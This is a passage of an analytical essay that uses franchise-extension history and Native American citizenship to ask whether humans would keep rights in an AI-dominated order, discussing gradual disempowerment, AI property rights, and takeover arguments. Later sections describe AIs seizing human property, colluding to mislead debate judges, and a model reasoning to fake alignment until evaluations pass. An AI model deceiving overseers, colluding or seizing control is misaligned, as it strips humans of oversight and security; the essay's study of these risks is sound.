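When a revolt threatens, the elite can offer the poor 70, but everyone knows it will stop paying once the danger passes. If revolt threatens in a share *q* of all periods, the poor receive 70 in those periods and 30 in the rest, which averages 30 + 40*q*. Patient people compare this with the 60 they would get from a revolt. The two are equal when *q* is 0.75.

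If the poor can threaten revolt in only half of all periods, concessions average 50, and the poor do better by revolting while they can. The elite can prevent this by giving them the vote, which guarantees them 70 and leaves the elite with 30 instead of nothing. If the poor can threaten revolt in 90 per cent of periods, however, the elite can hold on to power. It needs to pay the poor only about 63 in those periods to bring their average up to 60, and it keeps an average of 40.

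Impatient people are easier to buy off, because they get the money now and care less about losing it later. If the poor value each period only half as much as the one before, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The example also leaves out that the elite can sometimes put off reform, because poor people who expect to get the vote at the next crisis may settle for money in this one. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the formal statement of their result.

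The model implies, oddly, that a well-organized working class is less likely to get the vote, because it poses a threat so often that the elite's promises become believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century but did not become a real democracy until 1919. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote earlier.

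If revolt is never possible, the elite gives nothing and the poor get 30 forever. They are then in much the same position as Hume's creatures and can only hope for the elite's kindness.

### How well the theory fits

Acemoglu and Robinson's historical evidence comes mostly from Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Serious riots preceded the British reform of 1832, and rioters fought the police in London's Hyde Park a year before the reform of 1867. Sweden's Conservatives gave in to full democracy in 1918, while revolutions were under way in Germany and Russia. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Enlightenment ideas about equality cannot explain this timing, because educated Europeans had known those ideas for decades.

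Some of this evidence is disputed. *Why did the West extend the franchise?* quotes Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, as saying that he wanted to prevent the need for revolution. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that the paper misreads Grey's statements and makes other errors in presenting the evidence. The 1832 act is also an awkward case for the model because it left Britain with about 813,000 voters in a population of roughly 24 million, so the poor did not gain control of taxation.

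Unrest and reform in the same country may have a common cause, such as a slump. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen avoided this problem in *Workers of the World, Unite!* by testing whether European countries extended the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. They found strong support for the theory between 1820 and 1938, and some evidence that war also led to reform. But news of a revolution next door can inspire people as well as frighten a government, so this test does not completely separate fear from persuasion.

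Treisman raises a more basic objection. He reviewed democratizations since 1800 and concludes that deliberate choice by rulers can explain at most about a third of them. In most of the others, rulers were trying to keep power and lost it through mistakes, such as calling an election they expected to win. If he is right, the weak have often gained membership without the strong deciding it was worth granting.

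The model also assumes that the poor are a majority and that nobody can take the vote away from them once they have it. Neither assumption fits the groups discussed in earlier sections. Native Americans were a tiny minority, and southern states took the vote from most Black citizens within a generation or two. Acemoglu and Robinson describe the American evidence as "more mixed" and leave it out of the paper.

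### Why Congress acted in 1924

Native Americans made up about 0.3 per cent of the American population in 1924 and could not have threatened a revolt. On Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, Congress had no need to give them anything, yet it made them all citizens. The usual explanation is that Congress was rewarding them for serving in the First World War. More than 12,000 had served in the US Army, according to the Library of Congress' *Indian Citizenship Act*, although about 40 per cent of Native Americans were not citizens.

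Stein (1972), in *The Indian Citizenship Act of 1924*, rejects this explanation. In November 1919 Congress had already passed a law that let honourably discharged Native veterans become citizens by applying to a court, but few did. Stein doubts that Congress would have rewarded the same service again five years later. He also found no mention of the war in the committee reports on the 1924 act or in the record of debates.

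The 1919 law does not settle the matter, because it offered nothing to people who had not served. A Congress impressed by Native soldiers might well have wanted to do something for their families and tribes too. Teeters notes that most historians still regard the war as the turning point, though they have had trouble explaining the five-year delay. Her explanation is that politicians and Native people spent those years fighting over what form citizenship should take. The war probably made citizenship easier to support, but it does not explain why Congress passed this particular act.

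Another theory is that politicians wanted Native votes. The lawyer Jennings Wise, who represented several tribes, wrote in 1931 that Native voters could have decided the coming election in six western states. Stein points out that Wise's claim cannot be right for three of them. Congress had already made Native people in Indian Territory, now part of Oklahoma, citizens in 1901, and Arizona and New Mexico did not let most Native people vote until 1948. The bill's sponsor, Homer Snyder of New York, also assured a congressman who asked that it would not affect state voting rules. Wise is unreliable on this subject too. In 1925 he told Congress that citizenship was a reward for 77,000 Native soldiers, several times the number the Library of Congress gives for the army.

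Some Native Americans had campaigned for citizenship. In 1911, Native professionals founded the Society of American Indians to lobby Congress and educate the public. One of its leaders, the Yavapai doctor Carlos Montezuma, argued during the First World War that the government should not force Native men to fight for democracy abroad while denying them its benefits at home. He wanted citizenship to strengthen Native communities, not replace them. He had also helped create the Fort McDowell reservation, whose chairman sued Arizona in 1948 for the right to vote.

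By the 1920s the society was in decline, and Native opinion was divided. The society, the Pueblos and the Haudenosaunee had all opposed the citizenship bill of 1920, but only the society wanted American citizenship in principle. In December 1923 the question was considered by the Interior Secretary's advisory Committee of One Hundred, chaired by Arthur Parker, a Seneca and former president of the society. The committee declined to endorse immediate citizenship for all Native people because it feared that outsiders would take advantage of those who had lost federal protection. It asked that any citizenship law protect tribal property and treaty rights, and the 1924 act did include a clause on property. Native people and their allies therefore seem to have had more influence on the terms of citizenship than on the decision to grant it.

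In ASU Now's *Indigenous Act helped complete the work of the 19th Amendment*, the historian Katherine Osburn says that military service helped the bill, but its larger context was the wish to assimilate Native people. Allotment was still in force, and in 1917 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, Cato Sells, looked forward to the "ultimate absorption of the Indian race into the body politic". But the act did not serve that aim very well, because it let people become citizens without leaving their tribes. Teeters argues that Native protest forced Congress to accept this looser idea of citizenship.

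Stein's own explanation is a struggle among white politicians. Snyder's original bill, which passed the House, would have allowed the Interior Secretary to grant citizenship "in his discretion" to people who applied for it. The Senate Committee on Indian Affairs replaced this with automatic citizenship for everyone. Seven of the committee's eleven members were Progressives, reformers who distrusted the Interior Department after the Teapot Dome scandal. Stein thinks they changed the bill to keep power away from the department.

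This theory explains the change in wording better than any other, but Stein infers the motive mainly from who sat on the committee and what had just happened. The committee said that so many Native people were already citizens that it was "only just and fair" to include the rest. Both motives could have been at work. Granting citizenship also required the dominant group to give up little, because the states still controlled the vote, the Interior Department still controlled trust land, and Congress kept its plenary power. The act therefore suggests that a dominant group may admit people it does not need or fear when it gives up very little by doing so.

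### States that need their citizens

If AI systems took over most work, existing citizens might lose the leverage that workers and soldiers have had. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any AI system rebelling or even disobeying. They say that governments, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, and partly because none of them has ever been able to function without people.

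A state needs its citizens to work, pay taxes, and staff the army and the civil service. It therefore has reasons to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them, whatever its rulers want. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. As a last resort, citizens can protest or revolt.

AI could weaken each of these constraints. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth, the government could fund itself by taxing the companies that ran them, and would lose less by neglecting its people. Automated surveillance and weapons could let it predict and stop protests without relying on human police. Governments and companies would adopt these systems for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with rivals, and a company that insisted on keeping humans in charge might lose business to one that did not.

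Kulveit and colleagues do not expect elections to disappear, but the politicians who win them might rely on AI systems to advise them, write laws and interpret existing ones. People could be rich by today's standards and still have little say in where society goes. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce remarkable art and use modern technology to spread it but have little influence in the states around them. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

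The same risk appears in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. In the example above, suppose that automated police reduced what the poor could get by revolting from 60 to 20. They already have 30, so they would never revolt, and an elite that controlled the AI systems would not need to offer them anything. If AI also took over the jobs of the poor, the 30 would shrink too.

People are still far from unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues write that labour's share of American output has stayed around 60 per cent for more than a century. The federal government still gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, although some of the taxed income comes from investments rather than work.

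### Oil states as a test

Kulveit and colleagues' main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and do not need to tax their people much. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of important groups, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government. Several Gulf monarchies fit this description.

But the Gulf states are also evidence against a simple link between being needed and having rights. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreign workers make up the great majority of the population and do most of the work, yet they have far fewer rights than citizens. The citizens cannot vote their rulers out, but they get free health care, well-paid government jobs and other benefits that their labour alone would hardly earn them. In these countries membership brings more material security than usefulness does, though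 that security depends on the ruling families' goodwill.

Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed many countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic, though other researchers disagree. Oil states are only a partial guide to an AI-dominated order, because no state has yet stopped needing its people entirely. Norwegians still run their own government, army and economy, so their government would be helpless without them.

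### Starting as members

Norway's experience suggests that it matters whether people have power before the new source of wealth arrives. Humans would enter an AI-dominated order with citizenship, votes, courts and nearly all the property. Native Americans in 1887 had to persuade a government in which they had almost no voice. Humans would only have to defend what they already had, and they could start while employers and governments still depended on them.

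This is a real advantage, but people have lost such positions before. Black people were a majority of Mississippi's population in 1890, when the state adopted a constitution designed to stop them from voting. They had the legal right to vote, but white Mississippians had used violence and fraud to take control of the state government, and the federal government had stopped intervening. Native nations also began from a position of strength, and the terms of their treaties became harsher as they weakened.

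Neither precedent exactly matches the human case. Black Mississippians faced white citizens who also had votes and had allies in the rest of the country, while Native nations were never part of the polity that took their land. AI systems currently have no votes, so they could not outvote anyone. The more immediate danger is that a few people who control powerful AI systems would no longer need to obey the majority.

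In the earlier example, the elite keeps 30 in a democracy. If it could seize power with no risk of revolt, it would keep 70. To do so today, it would need the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, many of whom would refuse. Capable AI systems could reduce the number of people the elite needed. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can withdraw the vote, partly because it is hard to exclude people once they have organized parties. AI might make excluding them easier.

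### Using the vote to keep control

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) is mainly about how the law can identify which AI system caused a harm. It proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Critics might object that such companies would hasten gradual disempowerment by putting more wealth under AI control. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

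Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits from automation will go somewhere anyway, quite possibly to a few technology companies. A government could tax A-corps and give the money to people who have lost their jobs, or to everyone. High taxes discourage people from working, but they might have less effect on AI systems, which may have no use for leisure. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, let A-corps grow only if they have proved trustworthy, or require developers to train AI systems differently so that they do not all have the same goals.

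The proposal's one practical strength is that a public register of A-corps would help a government identify businesses, which it must do before it can tax or punish them. Votes have also brought real benefits in the past, and humans would be in a better position than Native voters in North Dakota because they would make up the whole electorate.

But Arbel and colleagues largely assume that votes would still control what governments do, which Kulveit and colleagues question. Madison's worry about rights that nobody can enforce also applies to votes. He assumed that the majority was the strongest force in a republic, but that was true because the majority also supplied most of the workers and soldiers. An election result is only an instruction to officials, and officials who have no need to obey it can ignore it, as Georgia's officials ignored a court ruling in 1832.

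Kulveit and colleagues argue that if most people lived on redistributed money from the state, the state would gain power over them while no longer depending on their taxes. In the 1950s, Senator Watkins used money the government owed the Menominees in a similar way, to press them into accepting termination. Money that people received by right, or from property they owned, would be harder to use this way if those in control respected human property.

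The vote is therefore most useful while governments still need human workers and soldiers. During that time, voters could introduce registers, taxes and limits on automated policing, protections that would be much harder to win later. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters will act in time, because companies that profit from AI will use their money to influence politicians and public opinion.

### People whom nobody needs for their work

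Another reply is that rich democracies already protect many people who do no paid work. Pensioners and severely disabled people keep their citizenship, their property and their access to the courts, and governments spend large sums on them. If the state served only people who were useful to it, it would presumably treat these groups much worse.

Pensioners are a weaker example than they seem. In most democracies they vote at higher rates than the young, so politicians need them even if employers don't. Nearly every worker also has a personal interest in decent pensions, because they have older relatives and expect to grow old themselves. An AI system would not share that interest, since it would have no parents to support and would not need to prepare for old age.

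Disabled people are a harder case for Kulveit and colleagues, because many have little economic or electoral power. They have families and friends who work and vote, and anyone can become disabled, but this has not always protected them. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilize people in institutions whom officials considered mentally unfit. Carrie Buck, the young woman in the case, was a citizen, and her lawyer was a friend of the law's supporters and barely defended her. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws. Disabled Americans won much stronger protection in 1990, after years of campaigning by disabled people, their relatives, and their allies in Congress.

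Their history shows that people can keep or win rights without being useful, but they did so in societies where other humans held power and could imagine being in their place. In an AI-dominated order, humans might not be needed at all, so dependent people could not rely on useful relatives to speak up for them. If a small group of humans still controlled the AI systems, sympathy and family ties might continue to protect some people. If the AI systems held power themselves, protection would depend much more on whether their developers had managed to make them care about humans, or whether they had their own reasons to keep humans' rights in place.

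## Whether AIs would keep humans inside a shared legal order

AIs might keep humans' rights in place because they need the same law to keep the peace among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson made this case in a short 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared humans living among far more capable machines to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have no skills to sell there, so they look for low prices, people they like, and laws that protect them from robbery. They have little reason to care what the locals value. Hanson thought humans could live comfortably on their property for a long time if the AIs applied the same law to humans as to each other.

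A retired foreigner usually has legal status but no vote. This limited membership works today partly for reasons that would not apply to humans in a legal order dominated by AIs. A mistreated retiree can go home or ask a consulate for help, and the host country wants to keep attracting retirees' money. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead compares humans to aristocrats, who adapted as the world changed around them. Many British landowners kept their estates after losing political power, but Russian landowners lost theirs within months of the 1917 revolution. The comparison does not explain why the newly powerful would respect the old owners' property.

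### Fear of being next

Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, at first doubted Hanson's claim but later partly accepted it. She described law as an agreement among a large group to side with whichever member is being robbed. A strong member who attacks a weak one must then face all the others. Anyone who wants to break the agreement must persuade a majority to switch sides at the same time, and anyone they approach might report them.

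Even a majority that could safely rob a minority has a reason not to, because its members would then belong to a smaller group that had just robbed its weakest members, and some of them would now be the weakest. Neither this reason nor the danger of robbing a minority depends on kindness, so both might apply to AIs. On this account, humans' powerlessness does not matter as long as there are many powerful AIs and none is stronger than the rest combined.

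Suppose ten equally strong blocs of AIs own 9 units of property each and humans own 10. If the blocs seize the human share and split it equally, each gains 1 unit. If the seizure also raises a bloc's chance of later losing its own 9 units by *p*, its expected loss is 9*p*, which exceeds the gain when *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. A bloc that cares only about its property should join the seizure only if *p* is below that figure.

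This threshold is fairly hard to meet. If the blocs were certain to rob exactly one of their members afterwards, chosen at random, each would face a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, which is not quite enough to deter them. But real blocs would probably differ in strength, and the weakest would have a much better reason to object.

The threshold also depends on how much humans own. If they owned 1 unit and each bloc owned 9.9, each bloc would gain only 0.1 from robbing them, and a 1 per cent risk of being robbed later would be enough to deter it. If humans owned 50 and each bloc owned 5, a bloc would gain 5 and should join in unless it was sure to be robbed later. Fear of being next therefore protects a small holding much better than a large one, which is a problem for humans because they would start with nearly everything.

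Grace warned mainly about clear dividing lines. Members of a group can coordinate without communicating if there is an obvious option that each expects the others to choose, which game theorists call a Schelling point. A sharp line between humans and AIs would provide one. Plotters would not have to risk asking each other for support, and a seizure limited to human property would give the blocs little reason to expect another. In the example, *p* would fall towards zero, and a gain of 1 would be enough reason to rob humans.

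She therefore thought humans would be safer among a wide range of AIs and human-machine combinations, with trade and friendship between them. The most dangerous design would give humans and AIs separate laws from the start.

### Property for AIs

In *The case for AI property rights* (last revised January 2026), Guive Assadi proposes giving AIs a stake in the existing law. AIs with lasting goals could earn wages, own property and make contracts, so they would have something to lose if property in general became insecure.

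Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, whose private and state wealth he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they could win a war over it. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing. His historical evidence is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation and seized peasants' crops. He told Daniel Filan (2026), in the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that industrial output fell by about 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. But a civil war was going on at the same time, and the Bolsheviks threatened almost everyone's property, so the collapse is weak evidence about what happens when a government robs one small, clearly marked group.

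Assadi also expects property rights for AIs to make companies train safer ones. A company could recover the cost of training an AI only if the AI willingly handed over some of its wages, so the company would need to give it suitable goals. Filan objected that a company able to do that could train the AI to do anything else the company wanted, and would not need property rights. Assadi agreed that this would be true if such control were sure to last, but he expects values to drift as people and AIs make new generations and copy some more than others. He wants a system in place that protects humans after that drift. If control turns out to be hard from the beginning, property rights would discourage companies from building such AIs at all.

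Denying AIs any rights could create the dividing line that Grace feared, because it would give all AIs the same grievance, whatever their goals. Assadi points out that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the remaining French killed.

### Trade instead of conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, offer another reason for peace, which is that humans and AIs could both gain more from trade than from fighting. They start from present law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. The developer may delete or retrain it at will, and police and courts would side with the developer. An AI with goals of its own therefore has a reason to disable humans before they can stop it, and humans have a reason to act first. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. In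 this table, the AIs' payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

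A right not to be deleted might not be enough to change this. Suppose the right gives AIs 1,500 when they submit to exploitation, which leaves humans with 3,500. AIs then do better by submitting than by fighting, which gets them 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting AIs than by leaving them alone, which gets humans 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would be possible. Humans would have to give AIs more than 1,000 to make submitting better than fighting, which would leave humans with less than 3,000. The right would also keep costing humans money, so AIs would have reason to doubt that humans would continue to honour it.

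Contracts work differently because they make both sides richer. A human might give an AI computing time in return for a vaccine design. If no court will enforce the deal, each side does best by taking what it is owed and giving nothing, so they don't trade and each gets 1. If a court makes the party at fault pay, each side gets 3 by keeping the bargain and only 2 when one of them breaks it. The two can trade repeatedly, and after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack. AIs would also need property rights, so that nobody could take their earnings, and the right to sue anyone who damaged them.

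This calculation ignores discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Including it puts a ceiling on what trade is worth, whereas Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/*d*, which is more than 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06 per cent. With one trade a day, that allows a discount of about 20 per cent a year. A patient AI could meet that condition, but the discount has to include the chance that trading will stop. An AI that expected humans to replace it within a year or two might still do better by attacking.

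Peace is also only one of two stable outcomes, because each side still does better to attack if it expects the other to attack. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run, peace is worth choosing only if the other side is at least 50 per cent likely to choose it too. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10 per cent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think law could help even if it had no other effect, because a public grant of rights would show AIs that humans intended to trade.

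### What humans would have to sell

Trade can keep the peace only while humans have something that AIs want to buy. Once humans had sold the resources AIs wanted, they would have only their labour left to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that labour could remain valuable even if AIs were better at every task. They compare an AI to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in fees, so she gains by paying a slower accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its machines, since humans do not need chips to live.

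Humans do need energy, however, and an AI that was short of it would get more done by using it all itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They also accept that the argument fails for an AI strong enough to defeat humans with almost no loss to itself. Assadi's version doesn't depend on human labour having value, because people who lived off their investments would still be owners, and robbing them might alarm other owners.

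Avoiding war would not guarantee humans good terms. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 of 100 units, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. War would then be worth an expected 40 units to each side, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 95 per cent, war would be worth 76 to them and 4 to humans, who might have to accept a peace that gave them little more than 4. Spirling found the same pattern in treaties with Native nations, where the terms became harsher as the tribes weakened.

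Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers a superintelligence that wants humans' goods but does not care about their welfare. If it had rivals, it might limit what it took so that humans would not move to one of them. Even without rivals, it might leave humans enough to keep them productive, as a long-lived autocrat does when setting taxes. An AI with no lasting stake in humanity might have to pay in advance for what it wanted, because it could not steal goods that humans had not yet made.

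In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires an AI that humans cannot punish, humans who cannot leave, and an AI that cares only about the near future. Removing any one of these conditions protects humans from that outcome, but the protection depends on AIs wanting what humans produce. It would do little for people who produced nothing of value to an AI but lived on land it could use.

Salib and Goldstein's plan could also help to divide humans from AIs. They would let AIs own property but deny them rights to privacy, to copy themselves freely or to improve their own abilities, because each could quickly make AIs more dangerous. They make no strong prediction about whether AIs would get the vote, and note that foreign companies and immigrants already have secure property without it. These limits look sensible while humans are in charge, but they would also write the division between humans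 and AIs into law, and it would remain there if power shifted.

### Hens' eggs and a city of mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject the idea that AIs' need for law would protect humans. They give their reasons in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. First, there may never be a society of AIs, because one AI might gain a decisive lead, or several might merge or build a joint successor. They do not claim to know that this will happen, but they think a plan starts badly if it depends on many AIs struggling to cooperate.

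Even if there were many AIs, they could respect each other's property without respecting humans' property. Two AIs could agree on what belonged to each of them without agreeing that humans owned most of the Earth. Assadi's argument depends on other AIs seeing an AI that robs humans as a thief. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn thinks he is a thief.

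They also think AIs would have ways of trusting each other that humans could not share. An AI might inspect another's mind to see whether it was honest, or redesign itself so that others could read it easily. Two AIs could build a third that both trusted to represent them. Humans could not safely join such a deal, because they could not tell from the third AI's design whether it would cheat them.

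This is a serious problem for Grace's argument as well as Assadi's. Robbing humans is risky for an AI only if other AIs take it as a sign of how they will be treated, and they do not need that sign if they can check directly. In the ten-bloc example, *p* could stay near zero even without a clear line between humans and AIs.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that humans could not rely on an AI's promise to protect them. A young AI might promise to look after humans if they let it grow more powerful, but once it was powerful, they could not punish it for breaking its word. It would probably also lack the human sense of honour, which Yudkowsky and Soares see as an accident of how people evolved. They compare the grown AI to an adult who does not feel bound by a promise made at age four.

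In a 2014 paper, researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute described simple programs that could read each other's code. One program cooperated only when it could prove that the other would cooperate, and two copies of it always cooperated, even in a one-time prisoner's dilemma. Humans cannot read an AI in this way, so an AI would lose nothing by deceiving them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the broken treaties with Native Americans as a precedent. Europeans who thought a tribe would have no later chance to retaliate had little practical reason to keep their word.

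Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. They cannot say when or how the human inhabitants would take over, but they are confident that the mice would end up with little real power. The example is persuasive for a case where the weak own nearly everything and rule the strong, but less so for one where they own a small share and rule nobody, because the strong would then gain much less by changing the arrangement. Unlike humans, mice also cannot understand a law or complain when someone breaks it.

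AIs might have less use for law than people do. University of Oxford's lecture summary *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) argues that people value general rules partly because they are biased, have limited memories and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. AIs without these limits might manage without such rules. But an AI with a perfect memory could still want what another AI owned, and Grace sees containing that kind of conflict as the purpose of law.

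### Slow integration and imperfect coordination

Assadi responds to the comparison with animals by noting that people cannot make an offer to an ant, whereas humans and AIs can already talk to each other. Grace had noted that if people could make ants an offer, they might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Assadi adds that a man selling ice cream on a beach could never understand how Amazon runs its business, but Amazon does not take his cart. This comparison leaves out that Amazon and the ice cream seller are both subject to a government stronger than either of them, and in an AI-dominated order the AIs might be that government.

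Filan said that people could treat pigs well to set a good example for future AIs, but hardly anyone does. Assadi replied that pigs do not observe a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might one day judge them. Every AI, by contrast, would know that more capable ones were coming.

Filan also suggested that AIs could limit legal protection to those who do useful work. Working AIs could then let humans be robbed and not feel threatened themselves. Assadi replied that each generation of AIs would become obsolete too and would want to keep its savings when it did.

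Filan then imagined a group of AIs that would never become obsolete and did 60 per cent of all work. Assadi thought the others might strike, demand higher wages or destroy the machines they ran on, which could make the robbery not worthwhile. But the strongest AIs could put copies of themselves on any hardware they captured, which gives them a motive that human conquerors never had. Whether the threat would deter the strongest AIs depends on how easily they could replace the weaker ones, and neither Filan nor Assadi claimed to know.

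Assadi's most important assumption is that AIs will gain power slowly. They are much better at some tasks than at others, so he expects a long period in which they work alongside humans. During that time they would earn money and make contracts under human law. By the time human labour was worthless, the AIs' wealth would depend on the same titles and courts as everyone else's, and replacing that legal system would mean deciding again who owned what.

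He accepts that this would not work if one AI suddenly overtook everyone else, but he puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve themselves without more chips, at only 5 to 10 per cent. AI systems have improved very quickly since he wrote, so that estimate may be too low. Even slow progress would help only if AIs could own things in the meantime, and the law currently treats them as property.

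He also doubts that AIs will be able to trust each other completely. Rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have reasons to hide their strength, or when they cannot bind their future selves. AIs may handle these problems better than people do, but neural networks are hard to read, even for the AI that runs on one, and one side could hide a flaw in an enforcer they built together. A less capable AI might be unable to inspect the design properly, which would put it in much the same position as humans. It could then become their ally in defending ordinary courts.

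The dispute is partly about how well AIs will be able to understand one another, a technical question that nobody can answer yet. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on perfect understanding, since AIs in the example would only need enough confidence in each other to bring *p* below 11 per cent. Assadi does not need every AI to be worried, because a few strong ones that refused to join could make a seizure less worthwhile.

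### Expropriation under a shared legal system

Assadi argues that the historical cases of rational expropriation by a more advanced society mostly involved groups that did not share a legal system. His clearest example is Tasmania, where British colonists fought the Aboriginal population in the early nineteenth century and exiled most of the survivors. He writes that the Tasmanians then died out, but many of their descendants still live there. In India, by contrast, the British let some princely families keep their lands until 1948.

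Assadi treats the removal of the Cherokees as a damaging mistake. He attributes it to racism and to the government's inability to police settlers, and says it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers. But the Cherokees were partly inside American law. They had federal treaties, and the Supreme Court had accepted their main legal argument in *Worcester*. The loss of trust was real, but tribes suffered most in the wars that followed, and the United States kept acquiring land.

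Allotment is a more serious problem for his argument because it worked almost entirely through the legal system, and many who lost their plots were citizens. White farmers did not conclude that their own deeds were in danger. The rule in *Lone Wolf* applied only to tribes, and settlers who won Kiowa land in the lottery could get secure title to it. American farming prospered in the decade after the decision.

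Even Alaska provides a counterexample. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the government owed a Tlingit clan no compensation for timber it had sold from land the clan claimed, because Congress had never recognized the clan's ownership. The clan's members were American citizens by then, and the ruling did not threaten anyone who held an ordinary deed. In 1971, when Native land claims in Alaska were holding up an oil pipeline, Congress settled them by granting about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion.

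To illustrate the fear of being next, Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who turned against the Nazi government only when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish descent. The same history shows how long a government can deny one group the protection it gives others. German Jews had been citizens with the same courts as everyone else, yet the government took their property over several years while most other Germans kept theirs. Assadi attributes wars of extermination such as the Holocaust largely to irrational ideology, which AIs might not share. But Congress passed the allotment laws without an ideology of extermination, because settlers wanted land and many reformers thought they were helping.

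The record fits Grace's version better than Assadi's. Sharing a legal system protected weak groups when the rule they relied on also protected the strong. Yick Wo won his case under a clause that covers every person in the country. Lone Wolf lost under a doctrine that could never apply to a white landowner, and Chinese immigrants facing deportation lost under rules that applied only to foreigners. In an AI-dominated order, the security of human property would therefore depend heavily on whether it rested on the same rules as the AIs' property or on a special law for humans.

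Being inside the legal system had some value even for those who lost. The Kiowas and other tribes eventually won compensation, but only because Congress had become willing to reopen old claims. Humans could not count on AIs to do the same.

### AI lawyers

If AIs wrote the laws and contracts, humans might need AI lawyers just to understand what was happening to them. In some ways these lawyers could be better than any the tribes had. An AI lawyer could work on thousands of cases at once, remember all of them, and choose those most likely to produce a good rule, which would make it an ideal repeat player in Galanter's sense. Humans could pay for it from their property.

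If an AI served as the humans' advocate, much would depend on who controlled it. For more than a century, Native American tribes needed the U.S. Interior Department's approval for the lawyers they wanted to use against the department. A company or an AI that trained the humans' advocate, or supplied the chips it ran on, would have at least as much power over the advocate as the department had over the tribes' lawyers.

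Humans would also need a way to tell whether their advocate was loyal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics but cheats everyone else. The AI could offer humans tools for checking its honesty, but humans would not know whether the tools worked. Such deception has already appeared in tests. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of its model Claude to have unwanted goals. The model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations.

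One possible check is to have two AIs argue against each other before a judge, as lawyers do in court. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories the judge had not read. Two AI debaters argued for different answers and could support them with verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. This is encouraging, but the questions had known answers and the debaters had no reason to collude. Two AIs able to make the private deals that Yudkowsky and Soares describe could agree to mislead the judge.

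Another check is inspection. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams of researchers to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, without access to its training data or inner workings. That suggests humans should insist on a legal right to examine their advocate, including how its developers trained it. However, the model was much less capable than the advocates humans would eventually need to check, and it had not designed itself to escape detection.

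Weaker AIs that humans understood well could help check stronger ones. They would be useful only while they could follow what the stronger AIs were doing, and humans would have to make sure nobody had tampered with them.

### AIs that care about humans

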